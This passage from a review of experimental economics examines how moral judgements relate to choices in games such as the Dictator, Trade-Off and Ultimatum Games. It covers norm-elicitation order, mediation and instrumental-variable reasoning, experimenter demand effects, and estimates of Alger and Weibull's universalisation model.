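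*Social and Self-Image*, which the researchers registered in 2023, describes a design of this kind. Participants could keep some money or give it up to trigger a donation to a charity, with a one-in-twenty chance that their choice would take effect. The registration describes a "coherence principle", which the researchers had first proposed in *Prosocial behavior* (2022). It holds that people judge others by the standard they apply to themselves, because they don't want to look like hypocrites or feel inconsistent. Someone who has found an excuse for keeping the money should therefore accept the same excuse from others. People who have just given up money to meet a standard don't need the excuse, which would explain why those who gave judged others harshly.

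Their avoidance of information also fits the principle. In some treatments of the registered design, participants could click to learn which charity would benefit. Galbiati and colleagues found that active observers avoided relevant information when making their own decision and kept avoiding it when judging others.

But the harshness of the givers could also be due to sorting. Suppose half of all people rate keeping the money at 0.2 and the other half at 0.6, and only the first half give. Passive observers' ratings then average 0.4, while those of active observers who gave average 0.2, though nobody has changed her mind. But if chance decides who is active, sorting can't make the judgements of active observers as a whole more spread out than those of passive observers. So if the polarisation holds for active observers as a whole, facing the decision must have changed some people's judgements.

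Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet registered a follow-up in 2026 that deals with sorting more directly, with a planned sample of 1,200. Passive observers also decide whether to donate, but only after judging someone else, so the researchers can compare givers who judged before choosing with givers who judged afterwards. Judging first might itself change who gives, so they also planned to ask everyone about altruism at the start and use the answers to predict who would donate.

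These were judgements of other people's conduct, and people may be stricter or more lenient about their own. An effect of choices on judgements doesn't rule out the reverse, but it means researchers can't treat a judgement collected after a choice as a record of what the person thought before it.

### Asking before or after

Asking people for their judgement after they choose may invite excuses, but asking beforehand may change the choice. *Norm Elicitation in Within-Subject Designs* (D'Adda, Drouvelis and Nosenzo, 2016) tested for both problems in an experiment with 204 participants in Birmingham. In the game, a firm could bribe an official. An accepted bribe made both of them richer but cost a third player, the citizen, more than they gained. The citizen could then pay to punish them. Half of the participants rated bribery and punishment before they played, and half afterwards. Participants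 earned 50 pence whenever a rating matched that of another randomly chosen participant.

| Action | Rated before playing | Rated after playing the firm | Rated after playing the official | Rated after playing the citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a bribe | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.65 | −0.80 |
| Accepting a bribe | −0.77 | −0.84 | −0.80 | −0.82 |
| Punishing the firm | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
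| Punishing the official | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Playing the game hardly changed the ratings, which were on Krupka and Weber's scale from −1 to 1. No difference was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Rating first didn't clearly change behaviour either. Of the firms that rated first, 32 per cent offered no bribe, compared with 27 per cent of those that played first. Citizens who rated first spent more on punishing the firm for the largest bribe (2.35 units, compared with less than 1.5), but this difference too could be due to chance. With 34 people in each role and order, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

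D'Adda and colleagues also compared their results with earlier studies. Playing a game first never changed norm ratings by more than 0.25 standard deviations, and none of these effects was distinguishable from zero. Asking about norms first had more varied effects on choices. It raised giving in the Dictator Game by 0.80 standard deviations in a 2009 experiment by Krupka and Weber, and it raised offers in Bicchieri and Chavez's Ultimatum Game by 0.40, though this second increase was not statistically significant. D'Adda and colleagues therefore advise researchers who want to measure both norms and choices in the same people to ask about norms after the choice.

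That is good advice for injunctive norms, because participants who earn money by guessing the common rating have a reason not to bend it in their own favour. They have no such incentive when they report personal norms, and d'Adda and colleagues cite studies in which people gave self-serving answers to unpaid questions about fairness. This may be why Galbiati and colleagues found an effect of experience and d'Adda and colleagues did not. Another possible reason is that about three quarters of the Birmingham participants gave bribery the worst possible rating, and few people would defend it even after taking a bribe.

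The moral preference hypothesis is mainly about personal norms, so testing it involves asking people what they themselves think is right. Asking before they choose can prompt them to choose more morally, and asking afterwards can lead them to give answers that excuse their choice. A gap of several weeks between the question and the choice, like the one in Bašić and Verrina's study, reduces both risks but gives people time to change their minds.

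### Judging and choosing in separate groups

Researchers can avoid both problems by having one group judge the actions and another choose between them, as Capraro and Vanzo did with "steal", "boost" and their other verbs. The raters don't make a choice that they might want to excuse, and their answers can't influence the people who choose.

The drawback of using separate raters is that nobody knows what any particular chooser thought. Suppose that replacing "take" with "steal" leads 20 more raters in every hundred to call keeping the money wrong, and 20 more dictators in every hundred to give it up. The dictators who changed their choice may also have changed their judgement. Or they may have just disliked the word, while the dictators who newly thought that keeping the money was wrong kept it anyway. The averages would be the same in either case.

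D'Adda and colleagues point out another drawback of having one group judge the actions and a separate group choose between them. Someone who breaks a norm may not have recognised it, or may have recognised it and not cared enough to follow it. Only a study that records both the judgement and the choice of the same person can distinguish these cases. The two groups may also differ in their views, in which case the raters' answers are a poor guide to what the choosers believed.

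### Why a random label is not a random judgement

Capraro and Rand write that their experiments on the Trade-Off Game show a "clear, unambiguous causal effect of perceived morality on behavior". The researchers randomly assigned the label each player saw, so the experiments show that the label affected choices. But they don't show that the label worked by changing what players thought was right, because the researchers didn't randomly assign those judgements.

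Researchers often use mediation analysis to study whether a label changes choices by changing judgements. They first estimate how much the label changes judgements (a). Then they compare people who saw the same label but judged differently, to estimate how much more often people choose an option if they call it right (b). The product a × b is supposed to be the part of the label's effect that passes through judgement, and the rest is the direct effect.

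The trouble lies in b, because people who judge differently under the same label may differ in other ways too. Suppose half of the participants pay attention to the label, and both praise and choose whatever it favours. The other half ignore the label, toss a coin to decide which option to call right, and toss another to decide which to choose. Nobody's judgement has any influence on her choice. Out of 200 people who see a label favouring equality, we would expect these numbers:

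| | Chose equality | Chose efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Called equality right | 125 | 25 |
| Called efficiency right | 25 | 25 |

With a label favouring equality, 125 of the 150 people who called equality right chose it (83 per cent), compared with 25 of the other 50 (50 per cent), so b, the difference, is 0.33. With a label favouring efficiency, the pattern is reversed and b is the same. Switching the label from efficiency to equality raises the share who call equality right from 25 to 75 per cent, so a is 0.5, and raises the share who choose equality by the same amount. The analysis would attribute about 17 of those 50 percentage points (0.5 × 0.33) to judgement, when the true figure is zero.

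If the researchers had measured attention, they could have compared only equally attentive people, and the false effect would have disappeared. But they can control only for differences they have thought of and measured. The analysis can also underestimate the effect of judgement. It usually will if participants answer the moral question carelessly, because their recorded judgements will then predict their choices less well than their real ones would.

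### The label as an instrument

Economists often address this problem with an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause, is as good as randomly assigned, and affects the result only through that cause. If a moral label meets these conditions, we can find the effect of judgements on choices by dividing the label's effect on choices by its effect on judgements. This avoids comparing people who judged differently under the same label.

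Capraro and Rand didn't make this calculation, but their figures can illustrate it.

| | Label favoured efficiency | Label favoured equality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged equality right | 13.6% | 76.8% | 63.2 points |
| Chose equality | 5.6% | 47.2% | 41.6 points |

The ratio is 41.6/63.2, or about 0.66. If nobody reacts against the label, it changes the judgement of 63.2 per cent of people. These people account for the whole change in choices, since the label is assumed to affect choices only through judgements. So for them, judging equality right instead of efficiency would raise the probability of choosing equality by about 66 percentage points. Allowing only for sampling error, the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

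This is an illustration, not a reliable estimate, because the judgements come from raters in one experiment and the choices from players in another. Only the players had money at stake. If the label had moved the players' own judgements by only 50 points, the ratio would be 0.83. If it had moved them by less than 41.6 points, the ratio would be above 1, which is impossible for a change in probability, so the label would have to be affecting choices in some way other than by changing judgements.

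There are several other ways it could do so:

- The word "nice" may make people care more about morality, without changing their view of which option is right.
- People may dislike picking an option called "don't be nice", whatever they think of the resulting payoffs.
- They may want to look nice to the experimenter, or to themselves.
- They may do whatever the instructions seem to recommend.
- They may take the label as a sign of what most people choose, although Capraro and Rand's experiment with five earlier players' choices suggests that this matters little.

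Each of these would make the ratio too large. If they accounted for 20 of the 41.6 points, the effect of judgement would be 21.6/63.2, or 0.34. If they accounted for all 41.6, the effect would be zero. A preference for keeping the starting division would make the ratio too small, because the nice option always changed that division.

Moral prompts are even less suitable as instruments. If they mainly change how much people care about doing right, the calculation would divide a real change in choices by a near-zero change in judgements about what is right.

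### Demand effects

*Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (Zizzo, 2009) defines demand effects as changes in behaviour due to cues about what is appropriate. They can be social, when people feel pressure to please the experimenter, or purely cognitive, when people use a cue to make sense of an unfamiliar task. Zizzo considers them a problem mainly when the cue pushes people towards the result the experimenter predicts, and recommends obscuring the experiment's purpose without deceiving anyone.

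Capraro and Rand reply that the cue is their treatment. This justifies using a label but doesn't show why the label works. Their labels are problematic by Zizzo's criterion, because they push people towards the choices the researchers predicted. This criticism applies less to the correlation across games, because nothing in the label suggests that generous people should follow it more than others do.

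Critics can object that obedience isn't morality, and Zizzo's definition covers both people whom the label persuades and people who simply do as they are told. Some cases are borderline, because people have many reasons to please an experimenter, including altruism and a wish to contribute to science. If Carla chooses as she does because she thinks it is right to help a researcher, her choice is moral, but it tells us little about why she shares money with strangers.

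Researchers can at least measure how far people will go to please them. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately create demand effects in both directions. They tell some dictators that they expect people to give more than they normally would, and others that they expect people to give less. If these messages are stronger than any hint in the ordinary instructions, the average amount people would give without any demand effect lies between the averages of the two groups.

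The same method can test a difference between two versions of a game. Suppose dictators in one version give $2.80 on average when the experimenter expects less and $3.30 when the experimenter expects more, while those in the other version give $1.80 and $2.20. The true difference is then between 2.80 − 2.20 = $0.60 and 3.30 − 1.80 = $1.50. Since the lower bound is above zero, demand effects can't explain the whole difference.

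De Quidt and colleagues applied this to eleven common tasks, with about 19,000 participants. The gap between the two messages averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and was between 0.2 and 0.3 in the Dictator Game. A stronger message, "You will do us a favor if you give more" (or less) than normal, widened the average gap to about 0.6 standard deviations, and the Dictator Game was again among the most sensitive tasks. In another experiment, people played a Dictator Game or an investment game twice, and were asked for a favour only the second time. About 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent didn't change and 5 per cent did the opposite.

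Other researchers have found even less response to a stated hypothesis. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 2,254 participants, including a Dictator Game. Participants who read the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the researchers expected, but not their behaviour. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, by Mummolo and Peterson, covers more than 12,000 participants. Telling some of them what the experimenters hoped to find did not alter the effects of the treatments.

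Outright requests to participants can also fail to overturn a result. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) asked participants in the two halves of an experiment to do the researcher a favour by shifting their choices in opposite directions, as a dishonest researcher might. They tested four well-known results this way, with students and two groups of online workers. The requests never removed or reversed a real difference, but in the larger online samples they could create a false one where earlier research suggested none.

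Capraro and Rand's experiment resembles that last case. Outcome-based theories predict exactly no difference between the two versions of the Trade-Off Game, but the labels push participants toward opposite choices, and the participants were online workers. A demand effect could therefore, in principle, produce a difference.

If participants were only trying to please the experimenter, that effect would have to be large. A shift of 41.6 percentage points is about one standard deviation, which is more than the average difference between people asked, as a favour, to do opposite things. The comparison is rough, because people may be easier to influence in a game where they are unsure what to do and have only 2 cents at stake. Still, if most people barely react to "we expect you to give more" but react strongly to "nice" or "fair", the moral content of the words probably matters. Dal Bó and Dal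 Bó's results also support this, since the golden rule raised contributions more than a bare suggestion did.

The bounding method can't show by itself whether the judgement causes the choice. It works only if the messages are stronger than the hints already in the instructions, and a mild statement of what the experimenter expects may be weaker than an option named "be nice". A request for a favour may be strong enough, but the message also mustn't change what people would want to do for other reasons, and a request gives a new moral reason to anyone who thinks that people ought to do favours.

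### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use arguments to change people's judgements and give the options neutral names. Some participants in a Trade-Off Game would read a case for equal division, and others would read an equally long case for the larger total. Since both groups would have read about morality, they should be about equally inclined to think about it and differ only in their conclusions. A separate research team could present the arguments a week before the game, so that participants would be less likely to take them as instructions. The chooser should earn the same from either option, and the experimenters should be unable to link choices to participants' names.

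People would also be randomly assigned to state their judgement before choosing, after choosing or not at all. The question can't affect the choices of people who are never asked, and people who judge first can't be excusing a choice they have already made. Dividing the arguments' effect on the never-asked group's choices by their effect on the judge-first group's judgements would give the same kind of ratio as before, but with groups drawn at random from one population. Two other comparisons would measure the rival processes. The difference in choices between people who judged first and people who were never asked would show how much the question changed choices, and the difference between judgements made before and after choosing would show how much choosing changed judgements.

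Testing several arguments of different strengths would help to show whether arguments change choices only by changing judgements. Suppose the ratio of changed choices to changed judgements is 0.65. An argument that changes the judgement of 40 per cent of people should then change the choices of 26 per cent, and one that changes the judgement of 20 per cent should change the choices of 13 per cent. An argument that persuades nobody should have no effect on choices. If it does have an effect, people are responding to something else, such as a wish to please whoever wrote it. The ratio could also differ between arguments because they persuade different people, some of whom care more than others about doing right. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 13-point change in choices, the researchers would need about 230 people in each group, or well over a thousand in all.

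An argument might still change people's choices by making them value equality for its own sake, even if they had no general wish to do what is right. To test this, the experimenters could follow Sliwa's example of the disputed land and tell some of the persuaded participants about a harm that equal division would cause in this case. Those who had come to value equality itself should be less likely to switch than those who wanted to do what is right.

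## Statistical comparisons of moral and social preference models

In an experiment, researchers could use arguments to change what people think is right, then check whether their choices change to match. Researchers can also compare explanations without trying to change anyone's mind. They write each explanation as a utility function, observe many choices by the same people, and check which function fits those choices best and which best predicts new ones.

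### How the comparison works

Suppose Carla plays 18 games. Researchers take a utility function with unknown weights, such as Fehr and Schmidt's formula with its α and β, and find the weights that make her choices most likely. Because nobody is perfectly consistent, researchers usually assume that she chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(u/λ), where u is the option's utility and λ measures how erratic her choices are. If she has two options and the utility of one is higher by λ, she picks that one about 73 per cent of the time.

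Adding a weight to a utility function never worsens its fit to the choices used to estimate it, even if the new weight captures only noise. Researchers therefore penalise functions for extra weights, or test them on choices left out of the estimation. They also need games in which the rival functions predict different behaviour.

### The universalisation model

The moral function in most of these comparisons comes from Alger and Weibull, who call a person with such preferences *homo moralis*. For two players,

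U(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

Here x is what the person does, y is what the other player does, and π is the money the person gets. The second term is the money she would get if the other player acted as she does. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends this to larger groups. A person's utility is then the payoff she would expect if each of the others independently switched to her strategy with probability κ, though she doesn't believe that they will copy her. She is selfish if κ is 0, and if κ is 1 she does whatever would pay her best if everyone did it. This resembles Kant's rule of acting only on principles that one could want everyone to follow.

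In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Ben each have 10 and can either keep it or give it up so that the other receives 20.

| | Ann's money if Ben gives | Ann's money if Ben keeps | Ann's money if Ben does as she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives** | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Ann keeps** | 30 | 10 | 10 |

If Ben gives, Ann's utility is 20 from giving and (1 − κ) · 30 + κ · 10 = 30 − 20κ from keeping. If Ben keeps, it is 20κ from giving and 10 from keeping. In both cases she gives if κ is above one half. So if she has no other social preference, her choice doesn't depend on what she expects Ben to do. If she is instead averse to inequality, she gives only if she is fairly confident that he will too.

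Unlike a personal norm, the moral term here is calculated from the payoffs, without asking Ann what she thinks is right. Two people in the same game can have different values of κ, but the right action under the model is the same for both. The model still counts as outcome-based under the definition that Capraro and colleagues use, because it needs only the payoffs attached to combinations of actions, even though one of those payoffs, π(x, x), may never be paid. Rewording the instructions doesn't change the moral term, so a person with fixed weights should behave the same way whether the instructions say "steal" or "take".

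The model is harder to apply to the Dictator Game because only one person acts, so Carla has to imagine that she might have been the recipient. If everyone gave g out of $10, she would get 10 − g half of the time and g the other half, which averages $5 whatever g is. Universalising therefore gives her a reason to share if extra dollars matter less to her the more she has, but not if every dollar is worth the same to her. With logarithmic utility, her best gift is 10κ/(1 + κ), or about $1.67 if κ is 0.2. She would give the same amount if she put a weight of κ on the recipient's utility, so this game can't distinguish universalising from altruism.

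### Six models of one game

*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) compares six models using 96 students in Zurich. One player moved first, and the other saw that move before choosing. Each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 5. Before learning their role, participants chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move, and they estimated how others would reply.

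As second movers, 45 participants always defected, 36 copied the first mover, nine always cooperated and six did the opposite of the first mover. The researchers gave each of these four groups its own weights and calculated the share of participants whose choices each model could explain, given their stated beliefs. Because a flexible model can explain almost anything, they subtracted the share of possible beliefs that would have been consistent with the model. They also used BIC, a standard measure of fit that penalises extra weights. Lower values indicate a better model.

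| Model | Participants explained | Score after allowing for flexibility | BIC, four groups | BIC, same weights for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 28% | 0.16 | 316 | 393 |
| Altruism | 40% | 0.02 | 323 | 398 |
| Inequality aversion | 53% | 0.28 | 263 | 361 |
| Social welfare | 76% | 0.26 | 208 | 371 |
| Social welfare with reciprocity | 76% | 0.26 | 218 | 377 |
| Universalisation | 70% | 0.33 | 289 | 398 |

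Universalisation ranked first on one measure, fourth on another and joint last on a third, where the best estimate of κ was zero. The data are limited because each participant made only three choices. The researchers also formed the groups using some of the same choices they used to test the models.

The model also needed very large values of the weight κ. Someone who cooperates as first mover and copies the other player as second mover gives up 20 when she returns cooperation instead of defecting, or 10 on average because she moves second only half of the time. She would earn 30 if both players followed her strategy, and an average of 27.5 if both cooperated first but defected in reply. She therefore returns cooperation only if 2.5κ is at least 10(1 − κ), which requires a κ of at least 0.8.

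### Eighteen games and a weight of about 0.1

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Van Leeuwen and Alger collected much more data per person. At Tilburg University, 136 participants played six sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, six trust games and six small Ultimatum Games. They made choices in both roles and stated what they expected others to do. The utility function combined κ with Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, allowing for universalisation alongside other motives.

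A trust game shows how the researchers could detect κ. If the first mover doesn't invest, both players get 30. If she does, the second mover either keeps 90 and leaves her 10, or gives some back so that both get R. Suppose Carla is sure that the other player would keep the money, doesn't mind being behind, and would give some back herself. If she cares only about actual payoffs, R doesn't affect whether she invests, because she never expects to receive it. If she universalises, investing gains her R − 30 in the imagined case and costs her 10 on average in the real one. She invests if κ(R − 30) is more than 10(1 − κ), which requires κ to be above one third when R is 50 and above one fifth when R is 70.

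Participants invested 46 per cent of the time when R was 70 and 18 per cent when it was 50. They also expected more second movers to give money back when R was 70 (31 per cent, against 19 per cent when it was 50). The estimate of κ therefore depends on how accurately people reported their beliefs. If some were more optimistic than they said, the estimate could partly reflect their optimism rather than morality.

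The main estimates leave out 24 participants whose choices the function described badly. The researchers estimated one set of weights for everyone, and then used the data to sort people into two or three types.

| Analysis | Share of participants | α (dislike of being behind) | β (dislike of being ahead) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two types | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
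| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three types | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Every type has a κ of about 0.1, and none is purely selfish. Assuming logarithmic utility improved the function's fit and raised κ to between 0.17 and 0.24.

A κ of 0.1 is far too small by itself to make Ann give in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can change her choice when combined with α and β. With only the α and β of the larger of the two types, she would give only if she thought Ben's chance of giving was at least 96 per cent. Adding a κ of 0.1 lowers that threshold to 82 per cent.

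Adding κ clearly improved the fit to the choices used in the estimation, by about as much as adding reciprocity did. It hardly helped to predict new choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each person's weights from 17 games and predicted the eighteenth:

| Motives in the function | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (random guesses) | 20.8% |
| Self-interest | 48.8% |
| Inequality aversion | 55.2% |
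| Inequality aversion and universalisation | 55.5% |
| Inequality aversion and reciprocity | 59.1% |
| All three | 58.8% |

By BIC, the best utility function included the moral weight κ for only 21 of the 112 remaining participants, compared with 77 for β, the weight on being ahead. Eighteen games may be too few to detect a small weight in one person, and κ noticeably improved predictions when the researchers assumed risk aversion and sorted people into one or two types. So there is reasonable evidence for a small average κ, but knowing how a particular person feels about being ahead and responds to kindness helps more in predicting what she will do.

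### Selling a lemon behind a veil of ignorance

If people universalise, reminding them that they could have been in the other role should make them less selfish. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, tested this with 453 participants in Toulouse. In each decision, a participant could take a gain G at a cost of L to someone already poorer. Participants made some decisions after learning that they had the active role, and others behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing only that they were equally likely to have either role.

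For example, one option earned the participant 10 and cost the other person 90, widening the gap between them by 100. A participant with a β of 0.05 loses 5 units of utility from the extra inequality, so she still takes the 10. Behind the veil, a κ of 0.1 adds a loss of 0.1 × 90 = 9. She refuses because her total loss of 14 is more than the 10 she would gain.

The researchers also described half of the decisions as the sale of a defective good to a buyer and the rest in neutral terms. Each participant made 40 decisions, in two sets of 20 that used the same payoffs. The table shows the average number of selfish choices per set.

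| | Neutral wording | Market wording |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew their role | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| Behind the veil | 6.5 | 8.2 |

The veil made people less selfish, as the model predicts. With neutral wording, the same people chose selfishly 15 percentage points less often behind the veil, but they had always made the choices without the veil first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. When only people's first sets of choices are compared, the difference was about 7 points and was less robust. Imagining oneself as the buyer might also arouse sympathy, but the analysis attributes the whole effect to κ because it assumes that the veil leaves β unchanged.

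The market wording is a bigger problem because it raised selfish choices by 14 points among people who knew their role, though the payoffs were identical. A function calculated from payoffs can fit this result only if its weights change with the wording. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that their estimates of β and κ differed between the two descriptions, sometimes by a lot. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) reports that the estimates of κ were positive and significant. But if the description determines how much people universalise, researchers need a separate theory of how descriptions do this to predict what people will do in a new situation.

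### Universalisation as a theory of what seems appropriate

Universalisation might explain judgements better than it explains choices. Juan-Bartroli (2025), in *On Injunctive Norms*, points out that the model has the same form as Krupka and Weber's, in which people weigh money against social appropriateness. Dividing Alger and Weibull's formula by 1 − κ gives

π(x, y) + γ · π(x, x), where γ = κ/(1 − κ)

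The appropriateness of an action is then the money everyone would get if they all took it, rescaled so that the best action scores 1 and the worst −1. Researchers can therefore predict the ratings without collecting them. Juan-Bartroli tested the predictions in seven situations, each with two variants, by paying participants to guess the most common rating.

The theory did well in symmetric games with two actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, where participants rated cooperation as more appropriate. In the Dictator Game, it correctly predicted how ratings would change when dictators could also take money or when the recipient had earned the money. But the formula implies that giving $2 out of $10 is as appropriate as giving $8, and participants disagreed. They also rated an equal split most appropriate even when the dictator had done more of the work, although the theory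 implies that shares should be proportional to effort.

The theory failed more clearly in public goods games. Suppose each of four players has 10 tokens, and every token put in the pool pays 0.2 tokens to each player. If everyone contributes everything, they end up with 8 tokens each instead of 10, so the theory classes contributing as inappropriate. Participants rated larger contributions as more appropriate even when contributing was wasteful like this. They seem to have valued willingness to sacrifice for the group, regardless of the result. Juan-Bartroli can explain most of the failures by letting social preferences affect appropriateness as well, but this makes the theory somewhat less simple and therefore harder to refute.

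The theory also predicts ratings better than it predicts choices when an experimenter adds an option to take money. The new option changes the scale on which people rate the old gifts, but π(x, x) stays the same for each gift. So the standard model can't explain why people in List's experiment who would have given something gave nothing.

### Spite and morality in the Ultimatum Game

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe apply the function with α, β and κ to rejected offers. They prove that a person rejects some positive offers if and only if she has "spite", their term for a positive α, which means she dislikes having less than someone else.

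The reasoning is short. Suppose Carla receives an offer of t out of $10, where t is less than half. Accepting has a utility of (1 − κ) · t − α · (10 − 2t), and rejecting has a utility of zero. She is indifferent when

t = 10α / (1 − κ + 2α)

A responder with no spite (α = 0) accepts every positive offer, however moral she is. If α is 0.2, her lowest acceptable offer rises with her morality (κ), from $1.43 when κ is 0 to $1.54 when κ is 0.1 and $2.22 when κ is 0.5. Morality therefore makes her demand more only if she is already spiteful. But universalising discourages her from demanding more than she would offer as a proposer, because two people like her would then end up with nothing.

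This fits Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's finding that people who followed an arbitrary rule more strictly also demanded more. It may also explain why both generous and selfish dictators reject low offers. Using Van Leeuwen and Alger's data, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated three types of people and predicted how each would behave. Two of the types, which had a similar κ, would reject some positive offers, though one would give a substantial share in the Dictator Game and the other would give nothing. The predicted demands were lower than those in earlier experiments, and the researchers treat the exercise as qualitative.

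The proof shows that universalising can't explain rejections, but it doesn't rule out other moral motives, and the researchers acknowledge that morality involves more than universalisation. Someone who believes that people ought to refuse unfair offers could reject one without spite, and the formula has no term for that belief. The amplification also depends on the form of the function. A larger κ reduces the weight on Carla's actual money but doesn't change α, so her dislike of being behind counts for relatively more. In Capraro and Perc's formula, caring more about morality doesn't reduce the weight on money.

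The impunity game, where rejecting an offer costs only the responder, is a useful test of the model that combines universalising with inequality aversion. Neither motive gives a responder reason to reject a positive offer in this game, so the model predicts that she will accept any such offer. Yet responders in Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's study demanded substantial amounts, and they demanded more when told to do what was morally right.

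### One moral trait or several

In the simplest version of the moral preference hypothesis, people differ mainly in how much they care about doing right. Those who care a lot should then tend to be generous, cooperative and willing to punish unfairness. Chapman et al.'s large experiment is evidence against this version, because eight standard measures of concern for others fell into three nearly unrelated groups. Measurement noise probably doesn't explain this pattern, since it should weaken correlations within the groups as well as between them.

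Van Leeuwen and Alger's estimates for individuals don't suggest a single trait either. People with a higher κ tended to dislike being behind more (a correlation of 0.43) but to dislike being ahead (β) slightly less (−0.22). The negative correlation may be partly an artefact. κ and β can both explain why someone returns money, so overestimating one tends to mean underestimating the other.

*A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025) reports a series of experiments on judgements and choices with 575 participants. One player could take a bonus and leave another with nothing, or give up the bonus so that the other kept their points. In one version, taking the bonus destroyed the other player's points. In another, a lottery had already destroyed them, and taking the bonus meant not helping to recover them.

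In the first experiment, 75 people rated these actions and earned money for matching the majority. They largely agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the selfish action 0.26 on average and the generous one 0.82, and they judged destroying more harshly than not helping, though the payoffs were the same. The 70 people who made the choices in the second experiment agreed much less. They chose generously 33 per cent of the time on average, but some never did and others always did. Lugrin and colleagues sorted people into four types:

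- Some were selfish in every situation.
- Some were generous only when it cost them little.
- Some chose whatever gave the two players the largest total.
- Some mainly avoided harming the other player.

If people shared one norm and differed only in how much they cared about it, they would all find the same situations most worth a sacrifice, and those who cared less would sacrifice less. The last two types don't fit this, because one responds to the total and the other to the harm. The exact number of types is less certain. Statistical sorting can divide people into groups even when they differ only by degree, and in Van Leeuwen and Alger's data, one standard criterion favoured two types while another favoured three.

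Capraro and colleagues reply that morality has several dimensions, which people weigh differently. This is plausible, and Kurschilgen's participants did disagree about what was right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Eight measures have 28 correlations between pairs. A model with a single trait has to fit all of them with eight numbers, one for how strongly each measure depends on the trait. A model with three unrelated traits has 21 numbers to adjust (24, less three that don't affect the fit), so it could still fail. With five unrelated traits it has 30, enough to match almost any pattern.

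Defenders can limit this freedom by naming the dimensions in advance and measuring them separately from the choices. They can also use personal norms. In Capraro and Perc's model, Carla's generosity and her willingness to punish can be unrelated if she thinks sharing is right and punishing is wrong. But she has only one μ, the weight on doing what she thinks is right. Researchers could estimate μ from her ratings and choices in some games, then combine it with her ratings in other games to predict her choices there.

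Bašić and Verrina's results suggest that this might not work well, because people would give up about three times as much money, on average, to follow their personal norm in one game as in another. If each game needs its own μ, researchers can still use a person's moral ratings to help explain what she did in one game, but not to predict what she will do in the next.
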